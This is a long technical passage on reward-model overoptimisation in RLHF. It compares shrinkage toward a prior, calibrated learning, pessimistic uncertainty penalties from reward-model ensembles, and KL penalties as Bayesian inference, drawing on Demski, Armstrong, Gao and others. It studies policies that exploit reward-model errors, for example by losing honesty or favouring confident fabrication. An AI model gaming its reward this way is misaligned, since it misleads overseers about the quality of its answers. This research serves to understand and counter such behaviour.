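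Gao, Schulman and Hilton's reinforcement learning experiments support this defence, because larger reward models had a smaller β, the rate at which gains erode. Under their formula, cutting β by a third when α/β is 2 would put the peak 2.7 times as far from the starting policy and increase the gain there by about 80%.

But those proxies improved because the networks were bigger, with no prior added. Uniform shrinkage doesn't change which answer scores highest, so the defence applies only to a prior that treats some answers differently from others.

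### How the true reward function gets outvoted

Supporters of mixtures also hope that a system unsure which reward function is right will avoid answers that score terribly on any of them. Demski thinks the incentive to do so is weak, because moderate gains on many functions can outweigh a disaster on one.

For example, suppose the preference labels fit three accounts of what annotators were rewarding: accuracy, a confident tone and length. The developers want accuracy. Each function runs from 0 to 1, and the weights are in brackets:

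| | Accuracy (0.4) | Confidence (0.3) | Length (0.3) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, confident, false answer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Fair answer on all counts | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The system chooses the false answer, even though accuracy has more weight than either of the other two functions. As Demski explains, a weight sets the rate at which the system trades one function against another, but doesn't reserve a share of the outcome for that function.

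He estimates that the true function needs more than half the weight to be sure of any consideration at all. To see why, call its weight w and suppose that one available answer is perfect by the true function. That answer has a weighted average of at least w. An answer that is worthless by the true function averages at most 1 − w, so it can't win if w is above one half. The winner's true reward u must in fact satisfy

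$$w\,u + (1-w) \ge w, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u \ge 2 - \frac{1}{w}.$$

This guarantees a true reward of one third when w is 0.6 and 0.89 when w is 0.9. Below one half it guarantees nothing.

Demski regards this as a worst case. Plausible reward functions are weighted by how well they fit the same human judgements, so an answer that scores well on most of them will often score well on the true one too. He doubts that this remains true under strong optimisation. The candidate functions give similar scores to answers like those people have rated, but their scores differ more on unfamiliar answers. A search for the highest average score will therefore tend to favour unfamiliar answers, where several candidates may give extreme scores that outweigh the rest.

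One reader objected that an uncertain system would ask its overseers before doing anything that was bad under a plausible candidate objective. Demski replied that asking questions takes resources and brings diminishing returns, and that some candidates may differ in ways no available evidence can settle. The objection is stronger for reward models than for the far-reaching agents he had in mind, because annotators with time to check facts could distinguish accuracy from a confident tone with fairly little effort.

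Demski also mentions an alternative to averaging, which is to raise each reward function to the power of its weight and multiply the results. The false answer in the table would then score zero and the fair one 0.55. He expects this rule to have problems too, but under it, high scores on some functions can't make up for a zero on another.

Armstrong replied that the one-half threshold assumes the true reward falls roughly in proportion to what the system takes away. If losing something essential lowers the true reward steeply, the true function needs much less weight to prevent that loss. If the false answer scored −10 for accuracy instead of 0, its weighted average would be −3.4 and the fair answer would easily score higher. This works only if the developer knows about the steep loss and includes it. A mistaken candidate with steep losses of its own could dominate the average in the same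 way. Demski agreed that some further assumption was necessary, but he preferred to look for one in how the candidates are learned.

Armstrong developed his position later that year in *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019). He imagines a robot that can stand on a left or a right square. It assigns 50.1% probability to a reward function that gives reward only on the left and 49.9% to one that gives reward only on the right, and it has no way to learn more. The best policy is to go left and stay there forever, although this looks like a Goodhart failure. Even someone who favoured the right square would endorse the policy if they didn't yet know which function would get the higher probability, because moving back and forth wastes turns.

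Armstrong concludes that people fear one-sided optimisation because they know things about their values that they have left out of the model. One example is diminishing returns. If each further turn on a square gives slightly less reward than the last, the robot keeps going back to both squares. Another is the possibility of compromise. If a third square gives a reward of 0.7 under one function and 0.5 under the other, its expected reward is about 0.60, against 0.50 for the left square, so the robot settles on the third square.

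He would not worry much about a mixture that puts its reward functions on a common scale, includes any diminishing returns, and contains the ideal function without giving it an unfairly low probability. He considers the last condition the hardest to meet, because proxies tend to be too simple and miss something crucial, so any built-in preference for simple hypotheses will favour them over the ideal function. He and Demski largely agree on this.

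### Priors that leave out the truth

Bayesian methods often need realizability for their strongest guarantees, meaning that one of the hypotheses given prior weight must be exactly true. Without it, Demski points out, beliefs may never settle, and a systematic bias can persist through any number of updates.

For example, a developer wants to know how often annotators prefer answers in style A to answers in style B, and considers only two possibilities, 75% and 25%. In fact the annotators are evenly split. Each win for A triples the odds in favour of 75%, and each win for B divides them by three. After 100 comparisons, one style will typically be about ten wins ahead, which puts the odds in its favour at $3^{10}$, or about 59,000 to one. The developer is now almost certain that the leading style wins 75% of the time. If the other style later takes a similar lead, she will become just as certain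 of the opposite. More data won't help, because her prior gives no probability to an even split.

A forecaster who kept a record would notice if events she called 75% likely happened only half the time, and could adjust her forecasts. Demski wants learning methods that make this kind of correction, which he calls calibrated learning. He requires that nobody be able to improve the estimates systematically by raising or lowering them according to their size. The proof in favour of shrinkage shows only that disappointment is unpredictable to someone who believes the prior. Calibration makes it unpredictable to someone who compares past estimates with results, and it doesn't require a true hypothesis. Demski thinks calibration therefore deals better with regressional Goodhart, since a learner whose high estimates have repeatedly turned out too high can't go on accepting them.

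Calibration can also change which option ranks first. In Demski's example, a system's estimates above 0.99 are nearly always far too high, and the true values average 0.5. Once the learner corrects for this, the options originally estimated at around 0.989 rank highest. Landesberg's recalibration couldn't change the ranking this way because it never reversed the order of two scores.

The weakness of calibrated learning is that it needs examples, and Demski concedes that it doesn't solve extremal Goodhart. It guarantees only that estimates eventually become calibrated, so they may still be miscalibrated for extreme values of which the learner has seen few examples.

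The earlier example with normal rewards and errors can show how much this matters. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 contains a phrase that adds ten points to its score and nothing to its true reward. A developer who checks 1,000 random answers has a 90% chance of finding none of these, and her records will support halving every score. Yet a flawed answer that scores 10 gets an estimate of 5 and is really worth zero on average. The effect on best-of-N is as follows:

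| Answers sampled (N) | Chance that the batch contains a flawed answer | Average true reward of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.1 |

True reward rises and then falls, even though the correction looked well calibrated on the random answers the developer checked. Checking the highest-scoring answers instead would expose the flaw much sooner. This is harder in reinforcement learning, because the policy keeps changing and earlier checks cover answers it no longer writes.

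Armstrong accepted that his approach needs realizability and proposed to ensure it by definition. He specified a process that builds a set of preferences from observations of people and some stated normative assumptions, and defined the correct preferences as whatever that process produces. A large enough set of hypotheses must therefore contain them. He added that designers don't need to foresee every future problem, provided they define something that would recognise problems when they arise. Demski's intuition was that methods that don't rely on realizability would be more robust, partly because people don't have exact utility functions.

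A developer could define the true reward as the average verdict of 1,000 annotators who each have a day to check the answer. She could then test her prior against actual verdicts. But if the annotators still miss something that users care about, a realizable prior will miss it too.

*Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth (2026), examines a model of such an omission. In the model, a proxy rewards some valuable features of the world and ignores others, and every feature requires resources. If optimisation reaches the proxy's maximum, every ignored feature ends up at its lowest possible level. Neth takes the proof from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. If an ignored feature were above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly, use the freed resources for a feature that the proxy rewards, and get a higher proxy score.

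Neth mostly sets uncertainty aside, but the result applies directly to Demski's mixtures. If every candidate reward function omits the same feature, their average omits it too, however broad the prior looks. Neth similarly notes that using a set of proxies can help but may still miss features that nobody can measure.

Whether optimising the proxy does harm depends on the starting point. In Neth's example, true utility is the sum of two features and the proxy counts only one. Fully optimising the proxy gives a true utility of about 4.25, which is a loss for someone who starts at 6, with 3 of each feature, and a small gain for someone who starts at 4, with 2 of each. The theorem also covers only the long run, and Neth notes that it does not show how fast the ignored features decline. Best-of-100 selection stays far from the maximum of a reward model, so the theorem is a reason to worry more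 about prolonged training than about picking from a batch.

### When the belief becomes a proxy

The *AISC team report* takes Demski's objection a step further. Let $\hat V$ be the posterior mean under the right prior, and let $\tilde V$ be the value a developer actually computes, with an estimated prior and limited computing power. The developer's $\tilde V$ is a proxy for $\hat V$, just as the raw score was a proxy for the true reward. Because the developer picks the answer with the highest $\tilde V$, selection favours answers for which $\tilde V$ overestimates $\hat V$.

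The inequality that explained the optimizer's curse applies again. Let $D = \tilde V - \hat V$ be the error in the belief, w the answer with the highest $\tilde V$, and k the answer with the highest $\hat V$. Since $\tilde V_w \ge \tilde V_k$,

$$D_w - D_k \;\ge\; \hat V_k - \hat V_w \;\ge\; 0.$$

The estimated belief overstates the value of the chosen answer at least as much as it overstates the value of the best choice. The inequality also means that the expected true reward lost through the wrong belief, $\hat V_k - \hat V_w$, can't exceed the difference between the two errors. If the belief is wrong by the same amount for every answer, the developer loses nothing by following it. This fits the team's hope that Bayesian reasoning still helps because it has to "bridge less of a gap".

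The developer might try to correct the estimated belief by assigning probabilities to different priors and averaging over them. But those probabilities would also have to be estimated, so the same problem would recur. The team suspects that adding more layers of estimates doesn't help, because the estimated belief should already include everything the developer knows.

This seems right when there is no new information, but too pessimistic when there is. Smith and Winkler's model has an extra layer for uncertainty about the prior mean, and a batch of 100 scores is enough to estimate that mean almost exactly. But no batch of scores, however large, can show how reliable the scores are for a kind of answer nobody has checked.

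The team's simulation of safe and unsafe actions concerns this kind of reliability. An agent that knew which actions were unsafe could ignore their misleading proxy values. The team then considered an agent with an estimated belief whose errors, like the proxy's, were small for safe actions and large for unsafe ones. The Goodhart effect returned, again because of the unsafe actions.

The team chose the pattern of errors, so the simulation illustrates a mechanism but doesn't measure how often it occurs. The pattern is plausible, though. The team argues that the best actions usually lie away from the cases where designers have plenty of data, so an agent looking for them relies most on its prior where the designers know least. In a footnote, the team also admits to being "philosophically confused" about what would make a belief ideal, which makes it hard to say how far any estimated belief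 falls short of the ideal.

### What applies to a model that scores answers

Some of these objections apply even with just a reward model and two answers. A mixture of imperfect reward functions is still imperfect, and a developer with the wrong prior has no guarantee that her estimates will be right on average. But she can check them by having people grade a sample of winning answers and comparing the grades with the posterior means, and then adjust. One reader of the *AISC team report* argued similarly that incorrect priors are a problem for all Bayesian methods, but that the methods are often useful in practice anyway. He recommended priors conservative enough to provably limit the harm.

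Realizability, the assumption that the prior gives some probability to the true reward function, is also less of an obstacle to simple shrinkage than to learning human values from scratch. The James–Stein formula doesn't require a prior, though it only guarantees lower expected total error across all the answers, not lower error for the answer with the highest estimated reward.

Whether the true function is outvoted depends on how far the search can reach. Best-of-N can make any kind of answer at most N times as common as it was before. If one in a million of the language model's answers trades accuracy for extreme confidence and length, best-of-100 will return such an answer for at most one in 10,000 prompts. An agent that searches every possible plan has no such limit, and Demski mainly had this case in mind when he said that the true function might get nothing.

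Reinforcement learning falls between the two, and recent results put it uncomfortably close to Demski's case. Wang, Du and colleagues trained policies against Qwen reward models with a KL penalty, and the policies still lost almost all their honesty on questions about nonexistent things. A prior fitted to a model's answers from before training would have given little warning of this.

Other parts of Demski's case do depend on a more capable system. He argues that an agent can't completely model a world that contains it, which matters less for a developer who only has to predict how annotators will grade a paragraph. He also thinks that defending against an adversary requires choosing with some randomness, as quantilizers do by sampling from the better options instead of always taking the best. An ordinary language model writing 100 independent answers isn't an adversary, but a policy trained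 for thousands of steps against one fixed reward model can behave much like one. Training keeps whatever raises the score, so this can happen without any intention to deceive.

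## The case for penalising uncertain scores

Shrinkage moves an unreliable score toward the value the developer expected. Supporters of pessimism would rather lower the score, whether it is above or below that value, and lower it more when it is less certain. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) illustrates why with two answers that have almost the same estimated reward, where the slightly higher estimate is far less certain. Standard training favours the answer with the higher estimate because it treats the estimate as exact. The paper argues that direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

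### Lower confidence bounds and the three ensemble rules

The simplest penalised score is the lower confidence bound,

$$U - \lambda\sigma,$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the score's error and λ sets the degree of caution. If the errors are normal and λ is 2, the true reward lies above the bound for about 98% of answers. A developer who picks from a large batch needs a larger λ, because she wants every bound in the batch to hold at once. For a choice among k options, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, use $\lambda = \sqrt{2\log(k/\delta)}$, which keeps the chance that any bound fails below δ. With 100 answers and δ at 5%, λ is 3.9.

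An ordinary reward model returns one number with no σ attached. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, therefore used an ensemble, meaning several reward models that score the same answer. They trained five on the same comparisons and varied only the random seed, which changed the starting values of the last layer and the order of the training data. They combined the scores $R_1, \dots, R_K$ in three ways:

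$$\text{mean: } \hat\mu = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i R_i, \qquad \text{worst case: } \min_i R_i, \qquad \text{variance penalty: } \hat\mu - \lambda\hat\sigma^2,$$

where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the variance of the members' scores.

Coste and colleagues don't count taking the mean of an ensemble's scores as pessimistic. If one member scores an answer too high, the mean rises and the policy can exploit the error. The worst-case method uses the lowest score, which prevents this as long as at least one member doesn't score the answer too high. It also has no setting to tune, but it can be too cautious. The variance penalty lowers the reward of answers for which the members' scores differ.

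For example, suppose five reward models score two answers, and λ is 0.5:

| | Members' scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer C | 4, 4, 4, 4, −1 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Answer D | 2, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 3 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.45 |

C has the higher mean, but D scores higher under the other two rules. Whether D is the better choice depends on whether the dissenting member detected a real flaw or made a mistake. The scores also need a common zero point. If one member scored everything five points lower than the rest, the worst case would simply be that member's score.

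Running several large reward models is expensive, so Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, get an error bar from a single one. The last layer of a reward model turns a vector e, which represents the prompt and answer, into a score. Their error bar is proportional to

$$\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e},$$

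where the matrix M adds up the products $ee^\top$ for all the training answers, plus a small constant term. If the training data contain n answers with nearly the same vector, the error bar shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. It stays wide for answers unlike any in the data. The derivation assumes an infinitely wide network, so it is only approximate for a real one.

### An adversary who pays to distort the belief

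Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three ensemble rules from one formula. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They replace the single score with a belief p, which is a probability distribution over the reward r of an answer. An imaginary adversary may swap p for any other distribution Q in order to make the expected reward low, but pays a cost of β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The effective reward is what remains after the adversary's best move:

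$$\tilde r = \min_Q \left\{ E_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p) \right\}.$$

To find that move, let $C = E_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ and define a distribution $Q^*(r) = p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/C$, which shifts probability from high rewards to low ones. Then $\log(Q/p) = \log(Q/Q^*) - r/\beta - \log C$. Putting this into the KL divergence makes the two reward terms cancel:

$$E_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p) = \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,Q^*) - \beta\log C.$$

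A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match. The adversary therefore chooses Q*, and

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log E_p\!\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right].$$

If the belief is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the adversary moves its mean down by σ²/β and pays σ²/2β for doing so. The effective reward is

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

This is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). When β is very large, distorting the belief is penalised too heavily to be worthwhile, so the effective reward is the mean. As β approaches zero, the penalty on distortion vanishes and the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score in the ensemble, so the effective reward is the worst case.

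For a belief that isn't normal, the variance penalty keeps only the first two terms of a longer series. Answer C's scores are lopsided, and the omitted terms matter:

| β | Exact effective reward of C | Variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.78 | 2.80 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −5.00 |

In the last row, the variance penalty puts C four points below the lowest score any member gave it. Hahami and colleagues note that no distribution over the members' scores could justify a value that low.

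They suggest using the coefficient of the KL penalty from policy training as β, so that λ needs no tuning. They acknowledge that the two coefficients serve different purposes and needn't be equal. Oddly, setting them equal means that a developer who gives the policy more freedom also makes the adversary stronger. It can also make the uncertainty penalty very large. Coste and colleagues used a KL penalty of 0.01 in some of their reinforcement learning runs, which would make λ equal to 50, whereas a λ of 0.5 worked best in their best-of-N tests. Hahami and colleagues suspect that a tuned λ partly compensates for badly calibrated variances.

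### Why averaging over uncertainty can raise a reward

The same paper contains a second formula, in which uncertainty makes an answer more attractive:

$$\tilde r_{\text{opt}} = \beta \log E_p\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\right].$$

Hahami and colleagues derive their reward formula by treating the choice of an answer as an inference problem. They define a yes-or-no variable for whether an answer is "optimal", and assume that the probability of yes is $e^{r/\beta}$, with rewards shifted so that the highest possible one is zero. Averaging this probability over the belief about $r$ gives $E_p[e^{r/\beta}]$. They then apply Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior over answers, and find the reward that would make KL-penalised training produce the resulting policy.

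Like the posterior mean, the formula involves Bayes' rule and averaging, but it averages an exponential of the reward instead of the reward itself. If an answer is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2, its mean is 1. With β = 1, the optimistic formula gives 1.43 and the adversary's formula gives 0.57. If the belief about the reward is normally distributed with variance σ², the optimistic formula adds σ²/(2β) to the mean and the adversary's formula subtracts it.

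The increase comes entirely from the assumption that the probability of optimality is exponential in the reward. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) criticises this assumption as "peculiar and arbitrary" and attributes its popularity to mathematical convenience. *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023) interprets the formula more clearly, as the certain reward that a particular kind of risk-seeking gambler would accept in place of the uncertain one. The adversary's formula gives the equivalent reward for a risk-averse gambler, and the posterior mean gives it for a risk-neutral one.

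Optimism makes sense for a system that learns from its choices because, as *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) explains, it leads the system to try uncertain options more often and so learn their value. A developer could use it for that reason when choosing which answers to send to annotators. A policy in training against a fixed reward model gets no such feedback, so optimism would only draw it toward the reward model's mistakes.

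### Whether unfamiliar answers are average or bad

Shrinkage and pessimism disagree most about high scores with large errors. Take an answer with a score of 3, where the prior has mean 0 and variance 1:

| σ | Posterior mean | U − σ | U − σ²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.40 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| 10 | 0.03 | −7.0 | −47.0 |

In the first three rows, shrinkage lowers the scores more than penalising does. As the noise grows, the posterior mean falls toward the prior mean but never below it, while the penalised scores fall without limit. A developer using shrinkage therefore treats an answer with a meaningless score as average, whereas a penalty would eventually make her rank it below every answer she knows to be bad.

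*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) gives an example where assuming the worst is sensible. A designer writes a reward function for a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on a map without lava, so the reward function doesn't handle lava properly. The robot then has to cross a map with lava. It infers which true reward functions are compatible with the designer's choice, but that choice reveals almost nothing about lava. If its belief about lava were centred on zero, a robot that maximised expected reward would treat lava as harmless ground. The paper's robot plans cautiously and goes around it. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to plan cautiously, such as maximising the worst-case reward or comparing each state with a familiar baseline.

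Whether to presume that a language model's unfamiliar answer is worse than its usual output depends on why the answer is unfamiliar. Text unlike anything people write probably is worse, since there are far more ways to spoil an answer than to improve it. But an answer can also be unfamiliar because it is a correct proof that uses an unusual method.

A prior can express the pessimist's presumption. The penalties in the table ignore the prior, but a developer can also let the adversary distort a belief that already combines prior and score. That belief has mean m + b(U − m) and variance (1 − b)τ², so the effective reward is

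$$m + b(U-m) - \frac{(1-b)\,\tau^2}{2\beta} \;=\; m' + b(U - m'), \qquad m' = m - \frac{\tau^2}{2\beta}.$$

The right-hand side is ordinary shrinkage toward a lower prior mean. With β = 1, the lower mean is −0.5. This changes the estimate for the score of 3 from 0.03 to −0.47 when σ is 10, and from 2.40 to 2.30 when σ is 0.5. The correction mostly affects unreliable scores, and it has a limit because the variance of the belief can't exceed τ². To reproduce an unlimited penalty, the prior mean would have to keep falling as answers became less familiar.

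Part of the dispute is factual, and developers could check it by having people grade a sample of unfamiliar answers. They could then set the prior mean for such answers to match the grades. If the grades are near the average, the quality of the answers does not justify the extra penalty.

An example in *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows what each correction can contribute. Three answers have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the best answer with one of the others 1,000 times, and with the remaining one only once. The answer compared once has a 27% chance of winning. If it wins, a reward model that fits the data perfectly rates it infinitely far above the best answer, and no finite penalty can close that gap.

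A prior makes the rarely compared answer's lead finite. With a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1 for each reward, the most probable values after such an upset are about 0.45 for that answer and 0.27 for the best one. The rarely compared answer still ranks first, but adding a modest penalty for uncertainty would put the best one ahead. The same penalty would do harm if the rarely compared answer really were better.

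Zhu and colleagues propose changing the labels instead. After each pass through the data, their method moves every label part of the way toward the reward model's own prediction. When two answers have been compared only once, the label moves toward 50% before it has changed the rewards much, so the rewards for rarely compared answers stay near their starting values. This works more like shrinkage, with the starting value as the prior mean, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as an implicit penalty.

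### What a penalty costs and what it protects against

If the posterior mean is right, subtracting a further penalty from it can only lower the expected true reward of the chosen answer. Suppose two answers have posterior means of 1.2 and 1.0 and posterior variances of 0.8 and 0.2. Subtracting half the variance gives 0.8 and 0.9, so the developer picks the second answer and loses 0.2 of true reward on average. Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2024) prove in *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces* that the same holds for systems that learn from logged data, such as records of which adverts people clicked.

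A disastrous outcome should already have a very low true reward, and the posterior mean will include that loss. A developer who adds a separate penalty for risk because disasters matter more than successes would therefore count the loss twice.

The better reply is that the proof assumes a correct prior. Aouali and colleagues also derive an error bar for when the prior may be wrong. In the simplest one-dimensional version, the error bar widens by |V − m|/τ posterior standard deviations, where |V − m| is the distance from the prior mean to the truth and τ is the prior's standard deviation. A prior that is both narrow and wrong therefore does the most damage. On this view, penalising uncertainty gives up some expected reward to protect against a bad prior, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the prior might be.

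Economic theory has a version of the same idea. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1989 that people whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, including a dislike of unknown odds, act as if they held a set of priors and judged each option by its lowest expected value under any of them. Xiao and colleagues cite this result in favour of pessimism, but add that pessimism still lacked a justification from statistical decision theory alone.

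They do give an argument that needs no prior. Suppose each true reward lies within $e_i$ of its score. Let w be the answer with the highest value of $U_i - e_i$ and k the truly best answer. Then

$$V_k - V_w \;\le\; V_k - (U_w - e_w) \;\le\; V_k - (U_k - e_k) \;\le\; 2e_k.$$

If a developer picks the answer with the highest score after subtracting its error bar, the loss in true reward is at most $2e_k$, where $e_k$ is the error bar of the best answer. If she picks the highest raw score, the loss can reach $e_k + e_w$, where $e_w$ is the error bar of the answer she picks. That guarantee is much weaker because $e_w$ may be huge. For a developer who distrusts her prior, this difference is probably the strongest argument for a penalty. The argument still requires the true rewards to lie within the error bars, and the penalty guarantees little when the best answer is unfamiliar, because $e_k$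 is then likely to be large.

Pessimism has no advantage when rules are judged by their worst case over all possible problems. Xiao and colleagues proved that adding a multiple of the error bar to each estimate (optimism), subtracting one (pessimism) and leaving the estimate unchanged all come within a modest factor of the best achievable worst-case loss. On particular problems, pessimism does well when the data cover at least one good option thoroughly, while optimism does well when they cover all the bad options and neglect the good ones. If the data cover options at random, pessimism has the better guarantee in at least 99% of cases with 100 options, but possibly in only half of cases with two. Preference data usually contain plenty of decent answers, which favours pessimism for reward models.

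Zhang and colleagues warn that heavy penalties can keep training from finding a good policy, and they object to penalising each answer separately because this can be too pessimistic. Suppose a policy gives two answers equally often, and two reward functions are plausible. One assigns the answers 3 and 1, and the other 1 and 3. Taking the worst case for each answer gives an average of 1, although the policy averages 2 under either function. Zhang and colleagues make their adversary choose a single reward function for all answers, which they prove is less pessimistic. They also measure the policy's reward relative to a set of acceptable reference answers, so that training still pushes the policy to improve on them even under pessimistic rewards.

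### Estimating the uncertainty from a few models

All of these penalties depend on an estimate of uncertainty, which small ensembles estimate poorly. For K members with normally distributed scores, the relative error of the variance estimate is $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$. Hahami and colleagues point out that this is about 71% for five members. It would take 33 members to reduce the error to 25% and 201 to reduce it to 10%. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score and the higher terms of the series are even harder to estimate.

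Choosing the answer with the highest penalised score makes the problem worse. With five ensemble members, about 9% of answers get a variance estimate below a quarter of the true value. In a batch of 100 equally uncertain answers, around nine would therefore receive little of their proper penalty by chance. Those answers are more likely to be chosen, so the optimizer's curse applies to the penalty as well as to the score.

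Shrinkage also needs an estimate of σ², but an error in that estimate has a bounded effect. Suppose the score is 3 again, the true noise variance is 4, and the estimate is 71% too low or too high. The posterior mean is 1.4 with the low estimate and 0.4 with the high one, while U − σ²/2 is 2.4 and −0.4. For fairly reliable scores, shrinkage is more sensitive to the error than the penalty is. With a true noise variance of 1 and the same relative errors, the low and high estimates give posterior means that differ by 1.2 and penalised scores that differ by only 0.7.

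Adding more ensemble members would not fix errors that they all share. If every member overrates confident fabrication, they agree on a high score, and the variance penalty barely lowers it. Hahami and colleagues therefore make calibration a condition of their method, and they attribute part of the problem to the training labels. A label that records only which answer won is the same for a 51% preference as for a 99% preference, so the reward model never learns which comparisons annotators found close.

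## The case for limiting the policy instead of correcting the score

Shrinkage and pessimism both change the score, and both need an estimate of how noisy it is. Other researchers would leave the score alone and limit how far the policy can move from the reference policy. They reason that a reward model is most reliable on answers like those in its training data, which usually come from the reference policy or a similar model. A policy that stays close to the reference policy should therefore produce few of the strange answers that the reward model badly overrates, even if nobody has predicted which answers those are.

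### The policy that a KL penalty aims for

Write r(y) for the score of an answer y, and π₀ for the reference policy. Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximises

$$E_\pi[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

To find it, define a new policy

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y)) + \beta\log Z$. Putting this into the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

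$$\beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives essentially this proof and notes that the result was already known.

Under the formula, if one answer scores a point higher than another, training multiplies its frequency relative to the other by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. As β approaches zero, the policy writes only the highest-scoring answer.

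Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence from the reward model, and π\* is the posterior. Their main concern is that without a penalty, the best policy always produces the same top-scoring text, even if the scores are perfect. They think the penalty belongs in the definition of the goal because developers want a varied and fluent language model.

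Korbak and colleagues concede that their reading gives little guidance on settings and doesn't yet explain why the average score in some experiments rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Normally distributed scores would produce that pattern. If scores under the reference policy are normal with variance s², the formula raises their mean by s²/β at a KL divergence of s²/(2β²), so the rise is $s\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$.

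In the earlier example with normally distributed rewards and errors, s² is 2 and half of any rise in score is a rise in true reward. True reward therefore rises by exactly $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ and never falls. In that example a tighter limit would only lower true reward, so the case for limiting the policy must depend on other kinds of error.

### Two different priors

The prior in shrinkage describes how good an answer is likely to be, whereas the prior in Korbak and colleagues' reading of the KL penalty describes how often the reference policy writes that answer. A language model might respond to a hard maths question with a polite evasion 30% of the time and a correct proof once in 10,000 tries. The KL penalty's prior would then favour the evasion by 3,000 to one, although nobody would expect the evasion to be better.

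Shrinkage gives a score less weight when its noise variance is high, but the formula for π\* contains no noise variance, so it gives a noisy score the same weight as an exact one. In the earlier example, averaging four independent scores instead of using one would raise the shrinkage factor from one half to four fifths, but the KL-penalised policy would give the average no more weight than a single score unless the developer lowered β.

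A developer can use both priors at once, as Hahami and colleagues do by combining a belief about each answer's reward with a reference policy over answers. If she wants to maximise expected true reward minus the KL penalty, her objective is linear in the reward, so she can replace r with the posterior mean and train as usual.

### Common shrinkage is a larger KL penalty

Suppose that all answers to a prompt share the same prior mean m and shrinkage factor b. Replacing r with m + b(r − m) in the formula gives

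$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{m + b\,(r(y)-m)}{\beta}\right) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta/b}\right).$$

The terms in m are the same for every answer, so they cancel in the normalisation by Z. Training on the shrunk scores therefore produces the same policy as training on the raw scores with β/b in place of β. For example, halving every score at a β of 0.1 has the same effect as keeping the scores unchanged and setting β to 0.2. A developer who tunes β by checking the quality of the trained policy's answers has already made any correction that common shrinkage could make.

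Without a KL penalty, common shrinkage has no effect, because β/b is still zero. Gao and colleagues, who rescaled their proxy scores only after their experiments, similarly argued that rescaling earlier would probably have made no difference to reinforcement learning, because their training algorithm adjusts to the scale of the rewards.

A shrinkage factor that varies by prompt amounts to a separate KL coefficient for each prompt. If the factor b is 0.8 for arithmetic questions and 0.25 for requests for poems, a KL coefficient β of 0.1 becomes 0.125 for arithmetic and 0.4 for poems. The policy then stays closer to the reference policy where the scores are noisier. The two methods differ slightly in practice because shrinkage multiplies the whole reward for a prompt, which also reduces the influence of noisy prompts on the weights the network shares across prompts. This wouldn't matter for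 a policy flexible enough to reach the optimum on each prompt separately.

The equivalence fails when reliability varies among answers to the same prompt. The earlier answers A and B have scores of 3.0 and 1.6 but posterior means of 0.75 and 1.28. If the reference policy produces them equally often, training on the raw scores makes A 4.1 times as common as B when β is 1, and still 1.15 times as common when β is 10. Training on the posterior means with β at 1 makes B 1.7 times as common as A, a reversal that no KL coefficient can produce from the raw scores.

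### Quantilizers

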